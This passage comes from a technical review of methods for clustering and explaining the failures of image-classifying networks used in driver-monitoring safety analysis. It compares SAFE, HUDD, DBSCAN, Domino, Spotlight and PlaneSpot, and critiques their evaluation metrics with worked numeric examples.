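Here a is the image's average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Image E is 2.24, 2, 1.41 and 1 away from A, B, C and D, so a is 1.66. Its distances to F, G and H are 5, 5.83 and 5.66, so b is 5.50. Its score is (5.50 − 1.66) / 5.50, or 0.70. The average score over all eight images in the two clusters is 0.81.

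The SAFE paper prints the denominator as Max(b(i) − a(i)), which is probably a misprint of the standard Max(b(i), a(i)). Read literally for a single image, the printed formula would divide b(i) − a(i) by itself and give a score of 1 however bad the cluster was.

For the ten images, a MinPts of 2 gives the same two clusters as a MinPts of 3, and therefore the same index. At a MinPts of 4, only D is still a core point, which leaves a single cluster of B, C, D and E. The index is then undefined because there is no other cluster to compare it with.

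The index has two weaknesses here. First, it favours compact, round clusters, although SAFE uses DBSCAN because it can find other shapes. For example, if 21 images lie in a straight line, each 1 away from the next, and a tight second group lies 5 away from one end, DBSCAN with an ε of 1 separates them correctly. But the image at that end of the line is on average 10.5 away from the rest of its own cluster and only about 5 from the other cluster, so its score is about −0.52, as if it were in the wrong cluster.

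Second, noise points do not belong to a cluster, so a setting can score well just because it leaves out images that are hard to group. The index is therefore best read together with the share of images left as noise. The silhouette function in scikit-learn, the software library SAFE uses for DBSCAN, treats all noise points as one extra cluster unless the engineer removes them first.

### What other clustering algorithms assume

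| Algorithm | Main setting | Shape of clusters | Density of clusters | Isolated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of clusters | Compact, roughly round | Works best if clusters are similar in size and spread | Join a cluster |
| Hierarchical, as in HUDD | Where to stop merging | Compact | No minimum | Join a cluster |
| DBSCAN | ε and MinPts | Any | Same minimum everywhere | Become noise |
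| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size | Any | Can differ between clusters | Become noise |

K-means places a chosen number of centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps. With two clusters in the ten-image example, it groups I and J with F, G and H, and the centre of that cluster lands at (7, 4.6), in the gap between the two groups. With three, I and J get their own cluster. K-means can therefore pick out a rare failure, but only if the engineer chooses the right number of clusters. Attaoui and colleagues let their program choose a number from 5 to 35, using the bend in a curve of the total squared distance to the centres, plotted against the number of clusters. A few rare images hardly change that total, so the curve gives little reason to add a cluster for them.

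Hierarchical clustering, which HUDD uses, needs a rule for when to stop merging clusters. Ester and colleagues note that the stopping distance is hard to choose because it must be small enough to keep real groups apart and large enough not to split any of them. The SAFE paper's claim that hierarchical clustering is unsuited to irregularly shaped clusters is fair for HUDD's version but not for single linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair of images and so readily forms chain-shaped clusters. The group dropped hierarchical clustering from its later study because of low silhouette scores on HPD, which are weak evidence that it would do poorly on other networks.

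HDBSCAN avoids DBSCAN's reliance on a single ε. Suppose forty near-identical dark faces lie 0.1 apart and fifteen faces with a hand over the mouth lie 0.6 apart. An ε of 0.2 finds the dark faces and discards the others as noise, while an ε of 0.7 may merge the dark faces with a neighbouring group. HDBSCAN tries the full range of ε, records where clusters split and merge, and keeps the clusters that persist longest. Schubert and colleagues note that it also eliminates border points.

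It is unclear how much DBSCAN's ability to find clusters of any shape matters for failing images. In the median run, 90% of the failures of OC, the open-or-closed-eye network, were core points. The SAFE paper treats a high share of core points as a sign of complicated shapes, but the share mainly measures how crowded the clusters are. In a perfectly round cluster less than ε across, with at least MinPts images, every image is a core point. A better check is to run K-means on the same vectors and see whether it splits any of DBSCAN's clusters.

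### How the clustering goes wrong

One giant cluster is the easiest fault to spot, because it holds most of the images and a random handful of them have nothing obvious in common. It usually means that ε is too large. In the ten-image example, an ε of 5 puts everything in one cluster. SAFE may have come close to this fault with OD, the eyeglasses network, whose failures formed exactly two clusters in every run. The median number of failing images was 822, so an engineer who looked at five images per cluster would see only ten. HUDD found 14 clusters for the same network. To split a giant cluster, the engineer can lower ε or, as Ester and colleagues suggest, run DBSCAN again inside it with a higher MinPts.

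When there are many tiny clusters, the engineer keeps seeing the same kind of picture in different clusters. FLD, the face-landmark network, had 64 clusters for 1,554 failures, so looking at five images from each means looking at 320, about a fifth of the total. In the later study, a VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP and DBSCAN used 77 clusters to capture eight causes the researchers had planted in HPD's images. K-means pipelines with the same extractor used five or eight clusters but missed more causes across the six networks. Some splitting is useful. For example, SAFE separated faces with the right eye hidden from faces with the left eye hidden, and the group points out that the training set may lack only one of the two. Having too many clusters is also a less serious problem than having too few, because a person can merge two folders of similar pictures but may never notice a rare failure in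 a folder of 400.

Clustering can also label rare failures as noise. The SAFE paper describes ten images with the eye in an unusual position, which form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or less and become noise if it is higher. Attaoui and colleagues think a higher value is unlikely, because SAFE derives MinPts from all the dense regions, including the one with the rare images. But ten images make up only 0.6% of HPD's failures, so they barely affect the average silhouette score that decides MinPts. In the HPD run, MinPts was 9, already close to the limit of 10. Warning signs of this problem are a large share of images labelled as noise, or a known type of failure from the test records that appears in no cluster.

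Some clusters change with the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. This variation comes mainly from UMAP and K-means, which both make random choices. Schubert and colleagues explain that DBSCAN gives the same result each time for images in the same order, and that reordering can move only border points within reach of two clusters. The engineer can run UMAP and K-means with ten seeds and count how often pairs of images end up together. If two images share a cluster in nine runs, their grouping is fairly dependable, but if they do so in only three, it may be due to chance in how the map was made. Retraining the network under test also changes the clusters because it produces different failures. Over ten trainings with different splits of the data, the number of clusters for the gaze network ranged from 14 to 31.

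The hardest fault to notice is a high silhouette index for clusters whose images share no cause of failure. The index measures only how well the vectors separate, so clusters that reflect lighting instead of a cause of failure can still score well. Calculating the index on the UMAP map can raise the score further, because UMAP has already pulled neighbours together. The group also used the index to choose the number of PCA components, MinPts and which algorithms to study further, so a good final score is not independent support for those choices. The engineer should suspect the grouping if clusters match the camera, the cabin or the recording date more closely than anything the network should find difficult.

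### What to do with the noise points

Noise points are still failures. "Noise" means only that too few similar failures were nearby, and a dangerous situation can be rare in a test set. In HPD's test set, Attaoui and colleagues counted only six failures with the head turned about as far as it goes to one side, hiding part of the face. With a MinPts of 9, those six images could not form their own cluster, even though a driver in that position is probably not watching the road.

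The amount of noise can also vary greatly between networks. Every failure that is not a core point is either a border point or noise. Since 90% of OC's failures are core points, at most 10% can be noise. For HPD, the limit is 78%. An analysis that lists 24 clusters without the number of images outside them could be leaving out most of the failures.

The engineer should keep the noise points in a separate folder and look through all of them if there are fewer than a hundred or so. If there are more, it makes sense to start with the most dangerous wrong answers, such as "straight" for a driver who is looking away. Some of these images will have wrong labels.

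The next step is to cluster the noise points again with looser settings. In the ten-image example, running DBSCAN on I and J alone with an ε of 2 and a MinPts of 2 groups them together. Looser settings also produce more accidental groups, so each new cluster needs to be checked by looking at its images. Assigning every noise point to the nearest existing cluster is worse, because it makes that cluster harder to interpret and hides the rare failure again.

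Noise points also need separate attention before retraining, because SAFE selects new images by their distance to core points and is unlikely to pick ones that resemble only a noise point. If the carmaker has a simulator, it can recreate a noise image and make slight changes, such as moving the lamp or turning the head a few degrees. If the network fails on 18 of 20 variants, the image belongs to a failure region that the test set barely sampled. If the network fails on only one, the original failure was probably an isolated mistake.

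## Using correct predictions to find regions with high error rates

SAFE clusters only the images that the network got wrong, so the clusters don't show how common each kind of image is. A dense cluster of failures may mean only that the test set contains many images of that kind.

Suppose a head-pose network's test set has 3,000 frontal faces and 40 faces with one eye hidden. The network fails on 60 of the frontal faces (2%) and 20 of the faces with a hidden eye (50%). If we looked only at the 80 failing images, frontal faces would look like the bigger problem because they make up three quarters of them.

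If the test set resembles normal driving, the failure counts predict about 20 failures on frontal faces and 7 on hidden-eye faces in every 1,000 images. The failure rate measures how often the network is wrong when a driver is in a given position, which is about half the time for a driver who keeps one eye out of view.

The carmaker can calculate error rates without any extra access, because the test run that produced the failures also produced the correct predictions. The method that takes the least work is to keep SAFE's clusters, extract features from the images the network got right, reduce their dimensions with the same PCA, and count how many fall within ε of each cluster's core points. Ideally, the frontal cluster would have 2,940 correct neighbours and the hidden-eye cluster 20.

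Error rates are unreliable for small groups of images. With 20 failures in 40 images, the true rate probably lies between 35% and 65%. With 3 failures in 4 images, it could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods search labelled images for groups on which a network does badly, without being given a list of groups to check. A slice is a set of images that share some attribute. A slice on which the network does badly is an error slice, or failure region, and some papers call it a blindspot.

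Definitions differ in what they compare a slice with. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, compares images of a class that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it. *LADDER* (2024) compares a slice with its whole class. The choice matters for large slices. If a network fails on 20% of 900 night images and 2% of 100 day images, its overall failure rate is 18.2%. The failure rate on night images is barely above that average, although it is ten times the rate on day images.

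### Domino

The best-known black-box method comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It turns every image, correct or not, into a CLIP vector and then fits a mixture model. This kind of model treats the images as a blend of several overlapping groups, each with its own typical vectors, true labels and predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximise:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

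Here i indexes the images and j the slices. P(j) is the share of images in slice j. Image i has vector zᵢ and true label yᵢ, and the network's prediction for it is ŷᵢ. Under the model, the vectors in each slice follow a bell-shaped distribution. The program alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each slice and recalculating each slice's averages and proportions.

The weight γ (gamma) controls how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. At γ = 0, the model groups images by appearance alone. Suppose the network wrongly calls a frontal face "turned left". It gives that answer for 2% of the ordinary frontal faces in slice A and 50% of the faces with hidden eyes in slice B, so the prediction favours B by a factor of 25. If the face's vector has 128 numbers and each fits A better by a factor of 1.2, appearance favours A by a factor of 1.2¹²⁸, or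 about 14 billion, so the image goes to A when γ = 1. When γ = 10, the prediction favours B by a factor of 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, and the image goes to B even though it looks like the images in A.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They had found that adding the size of the error to the vector as one more number often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed it. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the network doesn't do badly on them. If γ is too high, the 60 frontal faces the network gets wrong can end up in a separate slice from the 2,940 it gets right, which is the problem Domino is meant to solve.

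Domino fits 25 slices and returns those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. This difference can miss errors that cancel out. If half the faces in a slice point left and half point right, and the network swaps left and right on every one, both mixes are 50–50 and the difference is zero. Domino reduces this risk by starting each slice with images that share one true label and one prediction. But nine head poses give 81 such pairs, so the carmaker would need 81 slices to start with one for each pair.

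Finally, Domino subtracts the average CLIP vector of the slice's most common class from the slice's own average, then searches a large list of phrases for the one whose CLIP vector best matches the result.

### Domino's results

To test Domino, the group built 1,235 combinations, each with a dataset, a trained network and at least one known failure region. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Some of the regions were rare kinds of image, some came from misleading correlations in the training data, and some had many wrong training labels. Domino found 36% of the regions, while earlier methods found less than a quarter.

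The main measure was how many of the ten images that a method placed most firmly in a slice belonged to the known region. This was lenient, because a method could score 10 out of 10 and still leave out most of a region with 400 images.

Rare regions were generally the hardest to find, so the hidden-eye faces may be hard to find too. For regions caused by correlations, a much simpler method worked better than Domino's mixture model. It sorted the images by true label and prediction, as in a confusion matrix, without using their content. A carmaker should try the simpler method first, since it takes minutes.

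For photographs, Domino ranked the region's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of region.

### Failure directions

A simpler black-box method is to train a second classifier to predict when the network will fail. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, did this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of vectors. They trained one SVM per class on CLIP vectors, using only whether the network had classified each image correctly. The SVM gives each image a score:

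h(x) = w · x + b

The vector w is the "failure direction", and the lower an image's score, the more it resembles the failures. Training gives the rare failures as much total weight as the correctly classified images, because otherwise the SVM could be 96% accurate on a 96% accurate network by never predicting a failure. To measure how consistent the failure pattern is, the SVM is tested on images held back from its training, and its accuracy on failures is averaged with its accuracy on correctly classified images. An average near 50% means the SVM found no useful pattern.

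In one test, a network classified celebrity portraits as young or old. Its training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the SVMs flagged as likely failures.

A chest X-ray example shows how to calculate failure rates from shares of failures. Among images without effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38.2% used the front-to-back view, which is common for patients too ill to stand. This view accounted for 55.4% of the errors, and the overall error rate was 12.6%. The network therefore failed on about 18% of front-to-back images and 9% of the others. The SVM flagged 28.1% of the images, more than twice the error rate, so most flagged images were not failures.

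Jain and colleagues also tried to correct the portrait network. They used the SVMs to flag training images, doubled the weight of those images and retrained the network. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| All faces | 79.5% | 79.6% |

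Accuracy in both weak groups rose by more than two percentage points but stayed more than 30 points below the other groups, while overall accuracy barely changed. Using the true group labels to double the weight of every image of a young man or old woman raised accuracy in the two weak groups only to 60.0% and 56.9%. Better detection would therefore have helped little, and the network needed a stronger correction, such as more images.

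Adding images did help in another test, in which one type of object in each broad category was rare in the training set. Adding 100 images per category chosen with the SVMs raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, while adding random images raised it to 71.2%. The advantage over random images was larger for the rare types. In a third test, the group generated artificial images from captions of hard cases, such as a white cat on grass, and retrained the network's last layer. This raised accuracy on the hard cases more than generic artificial images did, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

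The method finds only one direction per class. If the network fails on "straight" faces both in dim light and when a hand covers the mouth, that direction will blend the two causes or capture only the stronger one.

### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Two other well-known methods use the outputs of the network's internal layers, so the carmaker cannot use them as published. Their search procedures can still work with vectors from an outside feature extractor.

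Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*, searches for one compact region with a high average loss. Loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Each image gets a weight:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the region's centre μ and falls to zero further away, and τ controls how quickly it falls. The program moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst image. To find another region, the program reduces the losses in the region it has already found and searches again.

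For images, the group set the minimum region size at 2% of the dataset, which is about 61 of the 3,040 faces above. A region centred on the 40 hidden-eye faces would therefore have to include at least 21 others. If those were ordinary frontal faces, the region's failure rate would drop from 50% to about 33%.

On a network that guessed gender from face photographs, the first five regions Spotlight found contained mostly profile views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The individual images with the highest losses had a mix of problems with no clear pattern. The group judged these results by eye. Spotlight's results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

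Spotlight takes its vectors from the network's final hidden layer, but Eyuboglu and colleagues ran it on CLIP-type vectors instead, so the search does not depend on that layer. Spotlight also suits numeric prediction. For the face-landmark network, FLD, it could use the average error in pixels as the loss, with no need to choose a four-pixel tolerance first.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. This method takes vectors from the network's second-to-last layer, reduces them to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third, and fits a mixture model. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. The frontal faces would score 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 and the hidden-eye faces 0.5 × 20 = 10. Anyone with SAFE clusters and counts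 of nearby correct images can use the same ranking.

### How many planted regions the methods find

Plumb and colleagues also built SpotCheck, a stricter test than Domino's. It generates simple pictures of shapes and trains a network to recognise whether they contain a square. The researchers mislabel certain combinations in the training data, such as a square with a striped circle, so the network learns to fail on them. They know all the failure regions because they set every attribute of the pictures.

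A method gets credit for a region only if the groups it returns cover at least 80% of the region's images. A group counts towards this only if at least 80% of its own images belong to the region. The researchers repeated the test with COCO, a large collection of photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table also includes Barlow, an earlier method that uses a decision tree and features from a separate network.

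| Method | Source of features | Regions found, shapes | Regions found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Separate network | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | Network under test | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | Network under test | 88% | 48% |

With photographs, even the best method missed about half of the planted regions, despite the easier limits. False alarms were less of a problem with the shapes, where only 2% to 9% of the groups the methods returned matched no planted region. The researchers could not measure false alarms with photographs, because those networks probably had failure regions that nobody had planted.

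Many misses happened because a method merged two regions into one group. All four methods did worse when a network had more regions, and most did worse when a region required a more specific combination of attributes. They also did poorly on regions that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. SAFE may share this weakness, since its 512 features probably discard most information about position. Missing a region can also do harm later. Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that repairing one failure region often makes others worse.

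The planted regions were also extreme. With the shapes, the networks were almost always wrong inside a region and about 99% accurate outside it. A real region with a 50% failure rate is probably harder to find. Failures caused by deliberately wrong labels may also behave differently from those caused by missing training images.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results on how much worse methods perform without access to a network's internals. In Domino's tests on photographs, outside features beat the network's own by nearly 15 percentage points on the ten-image measure. Jain and colleagues also got worse results from the network's own features, and they suggest that a network may memorise rare training images instead of learning what they have in common. In SpotCheck, however, the methods with internal access did best on shapes, and PlaneSpot stayed ahead on photographs. CLIP learned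 mainly from images found online, so it suits photographs better than drawings of coloured shapes. IEE's simulated faces are somewhere between the two, and nobody has run these benchmarks on them.

### Rates that look worse than they are

A method that searches for errors can exaggerate the failure rate of the groups it finds. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% of these images that the network got wrong, a reader may conclude that the network always fails on them.

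The solution is to use half of the labelled images to find the groups and the other half to measure their failure rates. The engineer should assign the second half to groups by their feature vectors, without using the network's predictions. If the 60 failing frontal faces had formed a group with an apparent failure rate of 100%, the new images assigned to it would mostly be ordinary frontal faces, and the measured rate would fall to around 2%.

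### Describing regions in words

Methods increasingly use language models to describe failure regions. Alblas and colleagues distinguish "slice-then-tag" methods, which group the images and then describe each group, from "tag-then-slice" methods, which describe every image and then compare error rates between descriptions.

Their own method first uses UMAP and HDBSCAN to cluster correct and failing images together. It then shows GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster and asks for five words in order of importance. The clustering does not use the network's errors, so it cannot exaggerate an error rate by picking out failures in the way Plumb and colleagues describe. But it may fail to separate a small failure region from similar images that the network handles well.

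Ordinary records, such as which video an image came from, can sometimes be enough to find regions with high error rates. One of the group's collections came from three videos of military vehicles in Ukraine, and accuracy was 81% and 88% on two of them but 45% on the third. The carmaker should compare failure rates by camera, car and time of day before using any of these methods.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), researchers have moved towards tagging images with attributes before grouping them, because clusters of vectors often mix several attributes and are hard to interpret. A carmaker could use a vision-language model to check whether each face has sunglasses, a hidden eye or a hand over the mouth, then calculate the failure rate for each answer. The results are easy to interpret, but this method can only test attributes chosen in advance by a person or a model.

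Tagging errors can also hide a rare region. If the tagging model wrongly reports a hidden eye in 2% of the 3,000 frontal faces, it adds 60 faces to the 40 real cases, and the measured failure rate falls from 50% to about 21%. Testing many combinations of tags can also flag regions where the error rate isn't actually high. Ten yes-or-no tags produce 180 combinations of two answers, so a 5% significance test would flag about nine even if none of the tags affected the error rate.

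*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose reasons why a network misses or misplaces objects, finds images that fit each reason, and tests statistically whether errors increase with it. It is designed for object detection and segmentation, where a failure may depend on how objects relate to each other rather than on the general look of a scene. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* searches for groups of images that have high error and closely connected vectors. Its compactness score doesn't require known failure regions, which a carmaker won't have.

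A good description of a failure still may not explain it. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that an outside language model has no connection to how the network reached its answer. Their alternative works on networks that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin", and then use them to choose a class. The researchers can change one concept and see whether the answer changes. This test gives much stronger evidence about causes, but it requires a special type of network and access to its internals. The method also clusters only failures, so it doesn't provide failure rates by itself.

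LADDER also needs access to the classifier's internals. *CASPER* (2026) explains that LADDER converts the classifier's features into a space shared with text, then looks for sentences that describe how correctly classified images differ from misclassified ones. The multimodal framework for medical images instead treats the classifier as a black box and uses written reports or patient records to help find and explain slices.

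### When clustering failures alone is enough

Comparing failures with correct predictions is most useful when the network is fairly accurate and some kinds of image are much more common than others. The gaze network, for example, fails on about 4% of its test images, so a region where it fails half the time has about 12 times the average failure rate. The head-pose network, HPD, fails on 56% of its test images, so even a region where it always fails has less than twice the average rate. For HPD, a list of the different kinds of failure is probably more useful than a ranking of regions by failure rate.

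Clustering failures alone is also reasonable if the supplier provides only the failing images, or if engineers collected the test images because they were difficult. In the second case, the engineers can calculate a failure rate for those images but not for normal driving.

A cluster with a low error rate can still matter, because its failures may share a narrower feature that the network usually gets wrong. The 60 failing frontal faces, for example, might all have a reflection across the driver's glasses. If the test set has 70 such faces, the network fails on 86% of them, even though it fails on only 2% of frontal faces overall. SAFE might put these 60 images in a tight cluster, while a method that groups all 3,000 frontal faces could miss them. It therefore makes sense to cluster the failures first and then count the correctly predicted images that share each cluster's specific feature.

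## Testing whether the clusters match causes of failure

Counting correct neighbours shows whether a network fails unusually often on one kind of image, but not whether the failing images in a cluster fail for the same reason. Checking that requires knowing the reasons in advance, and nobody knows them for a carmaker's 1,580 ordinary failures. The SAFE group tried two ways around this. It damaged good images on purpose, so that it knew why the network then failed on them. It also compared clusters of ordinary failures with the settings the simulator had recorded for each image.

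### Planting causes in good images

The damaged images come from a comparison of 99 clustering pipelines, which Attaoui and colleagues first posted as *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* (2023) and published in a journal in June 2024. Each pipeline combines a feature extractor, a clustering algorithm and, in some cases, a method for shortening the vectors. The group ran the pipelines on six networks. Three classify head pose, gaze direction and whether eyes are open or closed, as in the SAFE experiments. Two are the steering-angle and car-position networks described earlier. The sixth, called the seat network below, detects a child left unattended in a car.

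For each network, Attaoui and colleagues took images that the network had handled correctly and changed each one in a known way that made the network fail. They used blurred, noisy, darkened and rescaled images for every network. They also used faces with masks, glasses or a hand in front for the head-pose network, and objects absent from the training data for the seat network. These make up the 29 combinations of network and cause mentioned earlier. They chose changes that resemble real conditions, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera.

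This design gives firm evidence about causes. If a network classifies a face correctly but gets it wrong once a mask is added, the mask caused the failure. An ordinary failing image may be dark, tilted and half hidden all at once, so nobody can tell which of these caused the failure.

### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same known cause. A pipeline captures a known cause if that cause accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. Coverage is the share of known causes that the pipeline captures.

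Suppose an engineer plants four causes (blur, noise, darkness and rescaling) and gets three clusters.

| Cluster | Images | Purity | Cause captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 blurred, 1 dark | 95% | Blur |
| 2 | 27 noisy, 3 blurred | 90% | Noise |
| 3 | 16 dark, 4 rescaled | 80% | None |

The average purity is 88%, but the coverage is only 50%. Someone who looked through cluster 3 would probably still notice the darkness. The rescaled images would be easy to overlook.

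Small clusters tend to have high purity even when images are grouped at random. A cluster of one image always scores 100%, and groups of five images drawn at random from four equally common causes average about 50%. Averaging can also hide a bad cluster. If every cluster counts equally, ten pure clusters of five images and one cluster of 450 that mixes two causes evenly have an average purity of 95%, even though 90% of the images are in the mixed cluster.

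Coverage has a different weakness. It doesn't measure how many of a cause's images end up in its cluster. If DBSCAN puts ten blurred images in a pure cluster and labels the other 290 as noise, blur still counts as captured.

### How the pipelines scored

Averaged over the six networks, *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* gives these results for three of the pipelines:

| Extractor | Shortening | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
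|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |

The study recommends the VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP, which captured 28 of the 29 causes, but its lead over ResNet-50 is small, at 3.4 points averaged over six networks. Missing one more cause in a network with five planted causes would lower the average by about that much.

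The bottom row matters most to anyone who wants to use SAFE as published, because it is the closest of the 99 pipelines to SAFE. Both combine VGG-16, PCA and DBSCAN, but the pipeline in the comparison kept 10 PCA components and SAFE keeps 256. That pipeline captured little more than half of the planted causes. The widely quoted figures of 94.3% and 96.7% are for a modified SAFE that uses UMAP in place of PCA, so a carmaker that runs the original can't rely on them.

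PCA and UMAP had scored about equally on the silhouette index when Attaoui and colleagues designed SAFE, but the two pipelines differ by 42 points in coverage of planted causes. The comparison is rough because the networks and the number of components were not all the same, but the similar silhouette scores were no indication that one choice might miss so many causes.

The recommended pipeline looks a little better than it is, for two reasons. The group chose it from 99 candidates and reported its score on the same images used to choose it, so some of its lead over the others is probably luck. A fresh set of planted causes on a seventh network would give a fairer estimate. Also, the 28 captured causes were spread over 174 clusters, about six per cause, so an engineer would have to recognise that several clusters show the same problem. Viewing five images from each cluster would mean viewing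 870 images across the six networks.

### Rare causes

The group then made some causes rare, so that each accounted for less than 10% of a network's failing images. Coverage with VGG-16 fell from 100% to 85%, so about one rare cause in seven had no cluster of its own. According to the study's abstract, its results hold even for rare causes. This is generous given the 15-point drop, although 85% is still far higher than the SAFE-like pipeline's coverage of common causes.

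"Rare" is also a loose term here. Among 1,580 failures, a cause that affects just under 10% can have 157 images, which is plenty for DBSCAN to form a cluster. The six head-pose failures in which the head is turned almost as far as it can go make up 0.4%. Testing causes that each affect a few percent of failures gives little evidence about whether clustering would find those six.

### Causes that are easy to see

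Of the 29 combinations, 24 involve a change to the whole image, which general feature extractors are good at detecting. The masks, hands and glasses are a better test because they change only part of the face. The VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP captured those as well. But the faces were tightly cropped, so a mask or a hand covers much of the picture, and a smaller change, such as a reflection on one lens, would be harder to detect.

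The seat network, whose planted causes include the unseen objects, had the lowest purity, at 79.7% with VGG-16. The other five networks must therefore have averaged about 97%. If an engineer picks five images at random from a cluster with 79.7% purity, all five show the main cause about 32% of the time (0.797⁵), compared with about 86% at 97% purity.

One plausible explanation is that objects the network has never seen need not look alike. A washing machine and a cardboard box have little in common visually, so an algorithm that compares appearance is unlikely to group them. If so, the weakness would extend to other causes defined by what was missing from the training data, such as the face that was new to the head-pose network, which was in every test image.

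Planted causes have a more basic limit when the pipeline uses an outside feature extractor. Such a pipeline would separate blurred faces from masked ones just as well if the network had classified them all correctly, so high purity shows only that the extractor can tell the alterations apart. The researchers could link each alteration to a failure because they knew the network had classified the image correctly before they changed it. The carmaker has no such record for its own failures.

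### Failures that nobody planted

The study also tested the pipelines on failures that the networks already had on unaltered images. The known causes of these failures were settings such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. The VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP had 87% purity and 100% coverage.

The drop in purity from 94.3% is believable, since real failures are messier than planted ones. The rise in coverage is not a real improvement, because the group now counted a cause as captured if it had the largest share of a cluster, even if that share was below 90%. Under this looser rule, cluster 3 in the three-cluster example would count as capturing darkness, and coverage would rise from 50% to 75% with the same images in each cluster.

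Purity also can't distinguish a good clustering from a random one for the open-or-closed-eye network, because 279 of its 283 failing images had the same label. Sorting those images into folders at random would give an average purity of about 98.6%. The gaze network is more informative because its failures are spread over eight borders.

The labels are also less certain than the planted ones. For example, one image has a gaze angle of 68 degrees, which is close to a border, but the network may have failed on it because the eyelid covered the pupil, and nobody tested this by changing the angle.

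### How much the simulator settings vary within a cluster

SAFE's own evaluation, which came before the comparison of pipelines, used simulator settings in a different way. Attaoui and colleagues reasoned that if a cluster has a common cause, its images should be unusually alike in at least one setting, such as the head angle or the direction of the lamp. For each cluster and setting, they calculated the reduction in variance:

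R = 1 − (variance within the cluster / variance among all failing images)

Suppose the head angles of all failing images have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and those in one cluster have a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 400 and 36, so R is 1 − 36/400, or 91%. An R of 50% would mean the standard deviation fell only from 20 degrees to about 14.

The table gives the results of this check and of two others that build on it. SAFE's figures are medians over ten trainings of the network, except for FLD, the face-landmark network, which the group couldn't retrain.

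| Network | Clusters with a 90% reduction in some setting, SAFE / HUDD | Explanatory clusters, SAFE / HUDD | Unsafe values covered, SAFE / HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD (gaze) | 100% / 93% | 86% / 86% | 92% / 71% |
| OC (eye open or closed) | 100% / 29% | 100% / 57% | 64% / 50% |
| HPD (head pose) | 90% / 82% | 90% / 88% | 80% / 60% |
| FLD (face landmarks) | 90% / 85% | Not tested | Not tested |

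The group answers its research question positively on the grounds that every cluster has a reduction above 50% in at least one setting. That is weak evidence, because random groups of images often pass the same test. OC's clusters had about 15 images on average, so take 15 failing images at random and suppose that each has 15 independent, normally distributed settings. For one setting, 14 times the group's variance divided by the overall variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. The variance is at most half the overall figure if that quantity is 7 or less, which has a probability of about 0.065. The chance that it happens for at least one of the 15 settings is:

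1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁵ ≈ 0.64

Nearly two thirds of random groups would therefore pass, though this figure depends on the assumptions. The simulators spread their settings evenly over a range, and the variance of evenly spread values changes less from sample to sample. This lowers the chance of passing to roughly one in four. Many of the settings are also related, such as the distances from the pupil to the two eyelids, so a group doesn't get 15 separate chances to pass.

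In the same calculation with normal distributions, however, a random group has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of reaching a 90% reduction in any setting. For GD and OC, every cluster reached it in all ten runs. The images in these clusters therefore resemble each other in something the simulator controls, and SAFE found that resemblance without seeing the simulator's settings.

The comparison with HUDD is less clear because SAFE produced more clusters. It had a median of 26 for OC, against HUDD's 14, and more for GD (25 against 16) and HPD (24 against 17). Smaller clusters tend to contain more similar images, as the SAFE paper notes when explaining the OC result, so halving each of HUDD's clusters might close part of the gap. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of clusters.

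The significance tests don't settle the question either. The group ran HUDD only once per network, so the tests don't account for how much HUDD's results vary. They are also one-sided and can detect only an advantage for SAFE. On HPD, all of HUDD's clusters had a reduction of at least 80%, compared with a median of 92% of clusters for SAFE. The p-value was 0.99, and the paper concludes that HUDD does not perform better. A one-sided test can't support that conclusion, and a p-value that close to 1 means the observed difference favours HUDD.

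### Explanatory clusters and unsafe values

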